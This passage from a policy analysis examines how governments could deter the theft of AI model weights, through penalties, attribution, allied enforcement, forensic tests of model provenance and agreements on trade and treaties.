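A larger penalty can also deter less than a smaller one if it is less likely to be imposed. Suppose Washington threatens a tariff that would cost China $100 billion, but Beijing sees only a 1 per cent chance that it would follow through after identifying the thief. With a 50 per cent chance of identification, the expected loss is $500 million, half the $1 billion required in the starting case. Sanctions that cost $3 billion and have an 80 per cent chance of following identification produce an expected loss of $1.2 billion, which is enough. But the sanctions deter theft only if whoever orders it cares about the sanctioned company's losses, and an intelligence service may not.

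Cutting *s* from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the required penalty by more than $5 billion, and better security may also raise *p*. Gekker and colleagues recommend that governments and AI companies invest together in protection that no company could justify paying for alone.

The benefit of security in the table depends on the victim punishing failed attempts as well as successful ones. If it punishes only successful thefts, the thief risks the penalty only when it gets the model. The chance of success then cancels out of the condition, and *L* must exceed *G* divided by *p* × *q*, or about $13.3 billion. Security would still prevent thefts, but it would no longer lower the penalty needed to deter attempts.

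### What a stolen model is worth

*G* is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. The developer's spending is a starting point, but much of it goes on experiments that a competitor might not have to repeat. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of models it released.

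A thief with its own capable engineers saves at least the cost of the final run. It also saves the cost of any experiments it would have needed to make that run work, but the size of this saving is uncertain. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the leaders can skip much of the exploration, because it can learn from publications, rumours and the leaders' models. If so, it would be expected to spend a larger share of its computing budget on final runs than the leaders do. Among the companies behind the leaders, the share was 22.6 per cent at MiniMax but only 12.3 per cent at Z.AI, compared with 9.6 per cent at OpenAI. Denain and Wu consider the evidence from these three companies inconclusive.

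Spending has risen quickly since then. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published their estimate, cites reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025. MiniMax spent $142 million on research computing in the first nine months of that year, and Z.AI spent $183 million in the first six. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That total includes the cost of running models for customers, which stealing the weights wouldn't save. The final training run still costs much less. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates that put the most expensive run up to July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars. These figures mostly cover computing, but staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing several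 earlier models, according to Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models*.

Sales could make a stolen model worth more than it cost to build. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), although the company made an operating loss. A Chinese thief could not expect to earn close to that, because it would need the chips to serve customers and many foreign businesses would avoid it. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

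Stealing a model also gives the thief only a temporary lead. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best openly released models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. If that gap holds, anyone willing to wait four months can download a comparable model for free. For a purely commercial thief, $2 billion looks like a reasonable guess for one current model, and $20 billion looks high. The higher figure is plausible if the thief can use the model to speed up its own AI research or wants it for more than sales.

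### Why a penalty equal to the harm is too small

WTO rules limit retaliation to the harm a breach causes. That limit would be enough to deter theft if every thief were caught and punished. If some escape, those who are punished must lose more than the harm they caused, or theft is still profitable on average.

Suppose the theft harms the victim by $2 billion and benefits the thief by the same amount. A failed attempt does almost no harm and so permits almost no penalty. A successful theft carries a 15 per cent chance of a $2 billion penalty, which is an expected loss of $300 million. The thief therefore gains $1.7 billion on average from a successful theft.

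A penalty capped at the harm deters only if the harm exceeds the gain (*G*) divided by the chance of punishment (*p* × *q*). If that chance is 15 per cent, the harm must be almost seven times the gain. Arbitrators once added 20 per cent to Brazil's retaliation against Canada. The same increase here would raise the penalty to $2.4 billion, but deterrence would require $13.3 billion.

If a thief sold a stolen model cheaply around the world, its developer might lose far more in profits than the thief earned. But trade arbitrators might recognise only a small part of that loss.

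The obvious remedy is to set the penalty at the harm divided by the chance of punishment, but this has two problems. A government or company that the victim wrongly accuses would suffer a penalty nearly seven times the damage. A penalty that large is also more likely to provoke retaliation, which makes the victim less willing to impose it. Raising the penalty *L* therefore lowers the chance of punishment *q*, and beyond some point *q* falls proportionally more than *L* rises.

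### Permanent copies and temporary penalties

Most penalties build up over time, so *L* depends on how long they last. Sanctions that cost the thief $2 billion a year take three years and four months to reach $6.7 billion. If the thief expects the victim to lift them after one year, its expected loss is $300 million, against an expected gain of $1 billion. Chinese officials have reason to expect early relief, because in 2025 Washington suspended its rule on the subsidiaries of listed companies within weeks of announcing it.

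The thief keeps its copy of the model after the sanctions end. Even after newer models overtake the stolen one, the thief can still use it to produce training data and test ideas, without a developer monitoring its accounts. Some of what the thief learns will go into its next model. Quickly cutting off the thief's access to chips adds to *L* and also reduces *G* during the months when the stolen model is worth most.

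A government may also care about things that are hard to measure in dollars. If its leaders believe the strongest AI will determine who wins a war, they might accept enormous economic losses to avoid falling behind. If *G* is set at $200 billion to represent this, the required penalty rises to about $667 billion, more than twice the $308 billion that the American tariffs might cost China over five years. No threat of that size over one theft would be believable. Security can still influence a government that sanctions can't deter, because it would still care whether the theft succeeded.

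States already under heavy sanctions are harder to deter, because *L* cannot exceed what the thief still has to lose and earlier penalties have taken some of that away. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) suggests that North Korea may be bolder in cyberspace than the United States partly because it has no large technology industry for others to attack in return. Other governments could give such a state something to lose by easing existing sanctions and threatening to restore them. Otherwise they have to rely on denial. A heavily sanctioned state may have too few chips to make much use of a frontier model, but it could sell a copy to a state that has enough.

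### Future trade as the stake

The calculation so far treats each theft as a single event. A government that trades with another for decades has more to lose, because stealing can end an arrangement that would have benefited it every year.

Let *v* be the yearly value of that arrangement to the would-be thief, and let *δ* be the value it puts today on a dollar it will receive next year. If discovery would end the arrangement from next year onwards, the thief stands to lose

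*δv* + *δ*²*v* + *δ*³*v* + … = *v* × *δ* / (1 − *δ*).

This sum replaces *L*. If trade is worth $1 billion a year and *δ* is 0.9, the thief stands to lose $9 billion. That is more than the $6.7 billion required in the starting case, so trade worth half the model's value each year is enough to deter the theft.

The threat of losing future trade deters the thief less if it expects AI to decide the contest between the two countries soon. Trade after that point doesn't affect its decision, because the winner will set the terms and the loser will have to accept them. Let *h* be the chance each year that this happens. The thief then discounts each future year by *δ* × (1 − *h*) instead of *δ*. If *h* is 20 per cent, the future trade at stake falls from $9 billion to about $2.6 billion. Even a 4 per cent chance each year reduces it to about $6.4 billion, which is just too little to deter the theft.

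The same belief makes the weights more valuable, so both sides of the condition shift in favour of theft. A government that would otherwise have kept the bargain also has less reason to do so once it thinks its rival is about to break it. The arrangement depends on uncertainty about when the contest will end. If both governments knew the exact year, neither would have any future trade to protect in that year. Both would then expect theft in the final year whatever they did, which would remove the reason for restraint in the year before, and so on back to the present.

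It is hard to establish whether governments hold this belief. According to Bengio and colleagues, progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. Some people in the industry are planning for acceleration. According to the commentator Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic's plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals otherwise. This is evidence about competition between companies, but it is little evidence of how officials in Beijing or Washington value trade in 2035.

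A government that expects the AI contest to be decided soon still fears some penalties. Losing access to chips this year could hurt it more than tariffs lasting a decade, because it needs the chips before the contest ends.

One weakness of threatening to end trade permanently is that both countries would lose from carrying out the threat and would soon have reason to make a new deal. If the thief expects such a deal, it will count only the trade it would lose before then.

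### When the victim is unsure who did it

A single value for *p* also doesn't account for the possibility that the victim may have several suspects. Baliga and his co-authors modeled this situation mathematically. In their model, at most one of several potential attackers gets an opportunity to attack, and only that attacker knows how much it would gain. The victim then sees a signal, such as the location of the servers or the style of the malicious code, which may point to the wrong attacker or appear when nobody has attacked. The victim benefits from punishing the guilty party and loses from punishing an innocent one, so it retaliates only when it is confident enough about who is guilty.

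A potential attacker in the model compares its gain with how much attacking would increase its risk of punishment. It faces some risk even if it does nothing, because the victim might punish it for somebody else's attack.

The main result is that one attacker's aggression encourages the others. Suppose China starts trying to steal model weights more often. When the United States next discovers a theft, it will suspect China more and every other country less. Russia, for example, can then steal with less risk, so it tries more often too. An intrusion that looks Chinese is then somewhat more likely to be Russian, which makes the United States more hesitant to punish China. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* argues that concentrating on China and Russia tempts other adversaries to become more aggressive.

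Governments have made the kinds of mistakes in the model. In the early 2000s, in a campaign later called Titan Rain, hackers took Army helicopter specifications and Air Force flight-planning software from American military networks. Investigators traced the intrusions to Chinese internet addresses, but the United States did not retaliate. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* attributes this to uncertainty about who was responsible. In 1998 American investigators wrongly attributed intrusions into military computers to Iraq, and the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. These cases don't show that one country's hacking led another to hack more, and nobody appears to have measured that effect for commercial theft.

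Better attribution usually strengthens deterrence in the model, but not always. In one example, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia, and punishes a suspect only if it is more than 75 per cent sure. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks but recognises the rest with 76 per cent confidence. That is just enough to retaliate, so it deters some attacks by both countries. Then it improves its sensors and detects every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. Iran can no longer trust a signal that points to Saudi Arabia, so it stops retaliating against the Saudis, who attack more. The extra Saudi attacks make Iran less sure about attacks that look Israeli, until it never retaliates and both countries attack whenever they can.

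Searching for perfect proof can backfire too. If investigators learn that North Korean hackers sometimes leave a distinctive piece of code, its absence becomes a reason to doubt that North Korea was responsible. In the paper's numerical example, this discovery raises the attacker's probability of striking from a quarter to a third. This gives AI developers a reason to ask whether a new monitoring tool also helps identify the intruder. Reducing false alarms is safer, since it always improves deterrence in the model.

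Another result seems to count against narrow sanctions. In the model, giving the victim the option of a harsher penalty always helps, but adding a milder one can weaken deterrence, because a victim unsure who is guilty will choose the mild penalty when it would otherwise have used the harsh one. A government that can always freeze the assets of a small front company may never do anything more. However, the model assumes that the victim would want to retaliate if it knew who was guilty. If Washington would not have used the harsh penalty against China anyway, a mild one that it does use is an improvement.

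Baliga and colleagues also find that a victim does better if it commits in advance to retaliating more than it would choose to after an attack, although it may do best to retaliate less when the evidence is especially ambiguous. It should focus on the opponents whose attacks are easiest to attribute, or whose decisions are most likely to change if the risk of punishment rises a little, rather than on the most aggressive ones. By that standard, a Chinese AI company that is trying to win Western customers would be a better target for threats than Z.AI, which is already on the Entity List.

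## What would an enforceable agreement against stealing AI secrets contain?

An enforceable agreement would ban governments from stealing AI models and also ban companies from using stolen ones, because outsiders can examine a company's products more easily than an intelligence service's files. Someone other than the accuser would decide whether a violation had occurred. No government appears to have proposed a complete agreement like this. Partial designs range from a policy that the United States could declare alone to a group of allies that jointly shuts out offending companies. The allied group looks the most promising, at least against companies that sell abroad.

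### A policy Washington could declare alone

Gekker and colleagues want the US government to decide how it would respond before anyone steals a model. A detailed, mostly classified document would guide American agencies after different kinds of attack, such as the theft of weights, sabotage of a data centre or pressure on a developer's staff. A much shorter public statement would warn other governments to expect consequences without specifying exactly what.

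After a theft, intelligence agencies would identify the culprit, and officials would choose a proportionate response from a range they had already agreed on. Independent researchers could help prepare this strategy by matching responses to types of attack and looking for gaps in the government's legal powers. No office is currently responsible for producing it.

Washington would not need anyone's consent, but it would have to carry out its threats, which it has often failed to do. A vague warning is easier to honour than a precise one, but easier for Beijing to dismiss. Another danger, according to Gekker and colleagues, is that if the government publicly names certain AI systems as strategic assets, it may draw attention to how valuable and vulnerable they are.

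### A US–China promise with agreed penalties

A bilateral pact could combine the 2015 promise with the enforcement terms of the 2020 Phase One trade deal. Each government would promise not to steal model weights to benefit its companies, whether by hacking or by recruiting employees. Each would also stop its companies from using weights that they knew, or should have known, were stolen. An accuser would present its evidence in private and give the other side perhaps 60 days to investigate. If the answer did not satisfy the accuser, it could impose a penalty from an agreed list, and the other side would not retaliate.

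The penalty would deter best if it removed a benefit that the pact had created. Suppose a pact cut American tariffs by 10 percentage points on the $30 billion of Chinese goods that Trump and Xi discussed in September 2026. Suspending the cut for three years would add as much as $9 billion in duties. That is more than the $6.7 billion needed in the earlier calculation's starting case, although American importers would pay part of it. China could avoid this penalty by not stealing, unlike the tariffs in force since 2018.

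The pact's weakest point is that the accuser would judge its own case. Neither government is likely to accept a penalty based on intelligence it can't see. American and Chinese specialists have at least worked on the problem together in Levite, Lu and colleagues' *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution*, produced jointly by the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. Official talks are more fragile. BNN Bloomberg's *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts* reported in July 2026 that American sanctions threats could unravel efforts to start a dialogue on AI.

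### Penalties inside the trade system

More than a decade ago Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser on cybersecurity, and the cyber specialist James Lewis suggested penalising commercial hacking through the trade system. A panel would hear a state's complaint, and if the state won, it could withdraw trade benefits from the offender. The trade system already has judges and a method for setting penalties. But WTO members would first have to write a clear ban on state theft into TRIPS, which many would resist, and the United States would have to stop blocking appeals.

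A smaller trade agreement might be easier to adapt. The CPTPP, a mainly Pacific pact that includes Japan, Canada, Australia and Britain, already requires members to give owners of trade secrets a remedy against state-owned companies as well as private ones. Its panels' rulings are final, so a losing government can't block one by appealing, as it can at the WTO. China applied to join in 2021, and the members could make an express ban on state theft a condition of entry. But the United States is not a member, and the pact has a broad security exception, which a government could invoke by saying that it took a model for its army.

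### An independent body to judge the evidence

*Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017) proposed a permanent body of 20 to 40 technical, legal and policy experts to investigate major hacks. Microsoft sponsored the study, which was written at RAND, an American research organisation.

Only a victim could request an investigation, and the victim would have to give investigators access to its network. The body would choose its cases, much as the US Supreme Court hears about 80 of the 7,000 to 8,000 petitions it receives each year. Members would analyse the evidence separately before trying to agree, and could publish a minority opinion if they failed. They would show their main findings to the parties concerned, presumably including the accused, and allow time for a reply. They would state in the published report how confident they were.

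Davis and colleagues proposed a body that governments could not join, though they could volunteer information to it. The researchers thought that governments often refuse to share their evidence, accuse one another for political reasons, and would steer the body away from cases that might expose their own hacking. Other proposals, including one from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, would have given governments a place in such a body. The body Davis and colleagues proposed would not impose or recommend penalties.

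An independent finding could persuade third countries even if the accused state rejected it. Davis and colleagues cite the Dutch-led investigation of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, shot down over Ukraine in 2014. Russia denied the findings, but the published evidence convinced most other observers.

The body's main weakness is that it would lack access to government intelligence, which may be the only way to solve a careful theft. Choosing its members would also be difficult. Davis and colleagues suggested drawing experts from companies such as Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Kaspersky and Huawei, but the United States has since banned sales of Kaspersky's software, and an American AI developer would be very unlikely to let a Huawei engineer into its network.

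### How an allied group would handle an accusation

Several proposals call for allied action without explaining how allies would judge a case. The distillation bill in Congress would require the US government to draw up a strategy for working with allies. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) calls for allies to coordinate controls on chips, cloud computing, software and skilled workers. A group of allies that shut out stolen models could use the same controls and adopt RAND's idea of independent experts.

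Suppose intruders copy an American developer's unreleased model in March. In September, a Chinese company with customers in Europe and Japan releases a model with similar abilities and some of the same quirks. The developer complains to the US government, which takes the case to the group.

Members could immediately pause new chip sales and cloud contracts with the accused company for up to 60 days, since a stolen model is worth most in its first months. Meanwhile, independent examiners would test the public version of the model. If it looked suspicious, they would ask to compare its weights with the stolen ones and inspect the company's training records. The company would see the accusation and have a month to answer. The examiners would then report their findings, and the member governments would vote.

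The voting rule could matter as much as the evidence. Suppose the group has ten members who decide independently, each with a 90 per cent chance of supporting a well-founded case. The case has only about a 35 per cent chance of passing if the vote must be unanimous, but about a 99 per cent chance if seven votes are enough. A government therefore has much less to fear from the group if it expects a unanimity rule.

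After a vote against the company, each member would use its own laws to stop the company from selling the model in its market, bar local cloud providers from hosting the model, and deny the company advanced chips. These steps would work poorly if the company had published the model's weights. The House Homeland Security Committee, which worked with another House committee to investigate American companies' use of Chinese models, points out that anyone can adapt and rename an open model and put it into other products without disclosing its origin.

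The company could end the penalty by withdrawing the model, compensating the developer and letting examiners check that its later models were not derived from the stolen one. The group would not make deleting every copy a condition for lifting the penalty, because nobody could verify it.

The group's weakest point is its members' willingness to act. Shreya Lad of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told Inkstick that key European allies depend more on Chinese markets than the United States does. These allies also have new reasons to doubt Washington. On 12 June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to block foreigners from its two most capable models. The company couldn't separate users by nationality on a shared service, so it switched the models off worldwide, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. Axios' *Trump puts allies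 on notice* (2026) reported that Washington lifted the restrictions by the end of the month but kept the power to withdraw access again. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not rely on access that a foreign government could switch off overnight, according to CEPA, another think tank.

The United States could offer its allies a better bargain by guaranteeing them access to American models in return for enforcement. Countries that used those models would then have something to lose if thieves undercut the developers. G7 leaders discussed access for "trusted partners" in June.

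### What could show that one model descends from another

Examiners would have to rule out innocent reasons for a resemblance.

| Evidence | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Closely matching weights | Both companies adapted the same open model |
| The same answers to secret planted questions | Somebody leaked the questions and answers |
| The same unusual mistakes | Both models learned from the same data |
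| Similar test scores | Both companies worked on the same skills |
| Missing training records | The company kept poor records or could not lawfully share them |

The weights are the best evidence that a model was copied. Developers start training from random numbers, so two models trained separately have unrelated weights even if they learn from similar data. Retraining a copied model usually leaves much of the original pattern intact. A thief can disguise a copy by reordering its internal parts without changing its answers, but examiners can compare features that reordering does not affect. Researchers at Stanford University developed a statistical test of this kind in 2025, and it correctly identified every related pair among 21 open models.

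A high score on a single measure of similarity proves little about whether one model was built from another unless examiners know how often unrelated models score as high. In July 2025 an anonymous group accused Huawei of building one of its Pangu models from Alibaba's Qwen, citing a correlation of 0.927 between certain statistics of the two models' weights. Huawei denied the accusation.

Unpublished training data can leave clearer traces of copying. In 2024 a team that included two Stanford students released an AI model as their own work. Engineers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest noticed that it could read ancient Chinese characters from bamboo strips and made the same mistakes as their own model, which they had trained for this task on unpublished scans. The students apologised and withdrew the model. ModelBest had released its weights openly, so nobody had broken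 in to get them, but a similar test could expose a model built from stolen weights.

A developer could plant such traces by training its model to give meaningless answers to twenty secret questions. An independently trained model would almost never give those answers, and a company that had only distilled the model would be unlikely to have asked the questions. Further training might erase some of the answers, but several matches would still be strong evidence of theft. The developer would need to deposit the questions and answers with the examiners before any theft. Otherwise it could find odd answers in a competitor's model and claim to have planted them.

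Examiners should also test only models they have some reason to suspect. Suppose a test of models' answers detects 90 per cent of stolen copies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of independent models. If one model in 200 is stolen, the test will wrongly flag about two independent models, and a flagged model has only a 31 per cent chance of being the stolen one. If examiners then compare weights using a test that wrongly flags one independent model in 10,000, and the two tests' errors are unrelated, the chance that any of the 199 independent models is wrongly flagged by both is about one in 5,000.

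Test scores are much weaker evidence of distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and coding than on abstract puzzles. This pattern could result from distillation, or from Chinese developers focusing their scarce computing power on skills that customers will pay for.

An agreement would also have to say who must hand over evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, said in April 2026 that they would work together to detect and publicly report copying, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). But customers can also reach American models through cloud companies, which often promise not to share customers' questions with the developers. CNAS says each company may therefore see only part of a distillation campaign.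 Investigators of an intrusion would have a similar problem if the thief had moved through several companies' computers.

### How a wrongly accused company could clear itself

A company that trained its own model should be able to prove it. Developers usually save copies of a model during training. Examiners could repeat a short stretch of training from one saved copy and check that the result closely matched the next. This would take far less computation than repeating the whole run. A thief would struggle to fake a convincing training history for a finished model.

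The accused company would worry about giving its own secrets to a competitor. Examiners could compare the two companies' model weights inside a sealed computer that reported only how similar they were. Chinese law might still stop a company from sending its records abroad, so the examiners should be willing to work in China. Refusing to cooperate could count against the company but should not be enough to convict it.

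An appeal should go to people who did not make the original decision. The US Entity List is a poor model because the same committee decides additions and removals, and it needs only a majority to add a company but must be unanimous to remove one. The UN Security Council adopted a fairer method for its al-Qaeda sanctions list after European courts objected that people on it had no proper way to challenge the evidence. An independent ombudsperson now reviews requests for removal. If the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it normally comes off the list unless every member of the sanctions committee votes to keep it.

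An allied group could adopt the same rule and also require the accuser to deposit money before members imposed any temporary restriction, as courts often do before granting an injunction. If the accusation failed, the deposit would compensate the accused company for lost sales. A developer would therefore think harder before accusing a successful competitor.

### Spying, cheating and protectionism

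No major power will promise to stop spying for national security, so any agreement would probably have to leave such spying out, as the 2015 understanding did. The ban on use would apply only once an intelligence service passed a copy of the stolen model to a company. A military contractor that never sold the model abroad would have little to fear from exclusion. The agreement would therefore protect developers' foreign sales better than it protected the United States from an enemy's army using a stolen model.

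Dodge and Hochberg argue that China would cheat on any agreement to control AI. They expect American courts to make the United States comply while the Communist Party protects Chinese violators. They also think verification is nearly impossible, because the same model can draft a legal document and then a phishing campaign without any change an inspector could see. They would rather the United States deny China chips and other supplies.

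Their argument is stronger against limits on developing AI than against a promise not to steal. A country that stops developing AI while its rival cheats may fall behind. The United States says it already refrains from stealing secrets for its companies, so it would give up little by promising to keep doing so. It would lose more if it gave China chips or tariff cuts in return for its promise, or if developers relaxed their security. An agreement should therefore grant its benefits gradually and require no reduction in security.

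Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that some goods get past supply restrictions too, and they cite estimates that the American advantage in these supplies could last five to ten years.

Countries outside the group may also suspect that it exists to protect American companies. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, reported in September that China's commerce ministry had accused Washington of seeking a monopoly over computing power and suppressing competition. China can offer these countries an alternative, a global AI cooperation organisation, which its top diplomat called for while the G7 was debating access to American models (Stan, 2026, *China pitches free AI for the developing world*).

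The group could answer this suspicion by holding its members' companies to the same standard and hearing complaints from outsiders. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* similarly proposes the same safety tests for every model, wherever it comes from. If the group had still not ruled against an American company after several years, outsiders would have good reason to call it protectionist.

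### What China might want in return

China has more AI secrets to protect than it did in 2015. In August 2026, its market regulator publicised what it called the country's first trade-secret enforcement case involving an industry-specific AI model. The case extended protection beyond source code to other technical information, according to MLex's *China charts broader trade secret protection for specialized AI models* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee says some Chinese developers now require large commercial users of their models to negotiate separate licences, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

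This gives China a growing reason to want foreign governments to respect its companies' secrets. A developer that gives its models away may still want to protect its training methods and data, but it has no need to protect the weights unless it starts keeping its best models private.

The common interest is still limited. Chinese companies can use their own regulator against former employees and domestic competitors without an international agreement. As long as American models are ahead, China would also gain more than the United States if both countries allowed theft. But China could show that it was serious before signing anything by letting a foreign developer use the same enforcement procedure against a Chinese company. Other governments could see the result, whereas they could not see whether China kept a secret promise to restrain its spies.

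### Enforcement in the superintelligence draft

The most detailed enforcement terms in a draft AI treaty concern development rather than theft. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people until it is safe. MIRI is an American organisation that believes such AI could cause human extinction.

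A council led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². Members would move their AI chips into monitored data centres. Inspectors could demand access at 24 hours' notice, and members would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

Countries that did not join would lose access to advanced chips, and members could ban imports of their AI services. MIRI explains that members would respond to anyone who seemed to be moving towards superintelligence first with sanctions, then with cyber operations, and finally by seizing or disabling the hardware. A country that wanted to leave would spend 12 months helping to neutralise its own large computing clusters, and could still face these measures afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence.

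An agreement against theft could borrow the import bans, the whistleblower protection and the rule that members can't escape a penalty by leaving. Scher and colleagues' chip monitoring would help less. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, which inspectors have some chance of finding, but a thief can store a copied model on a few disks. Inspectors in a monitored data centre might recognise an exact copy while it was running, but they might not recognise one the thief had retrained.

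Attacks on data centres would also be out of proportion to a commercial theft. Scher and colleagues justify harsh measures by the risk of human extinction, and even so they acknowledge that governments lack the political will to adopt their agreement. They also admit that its inspections could leak sensitive information.
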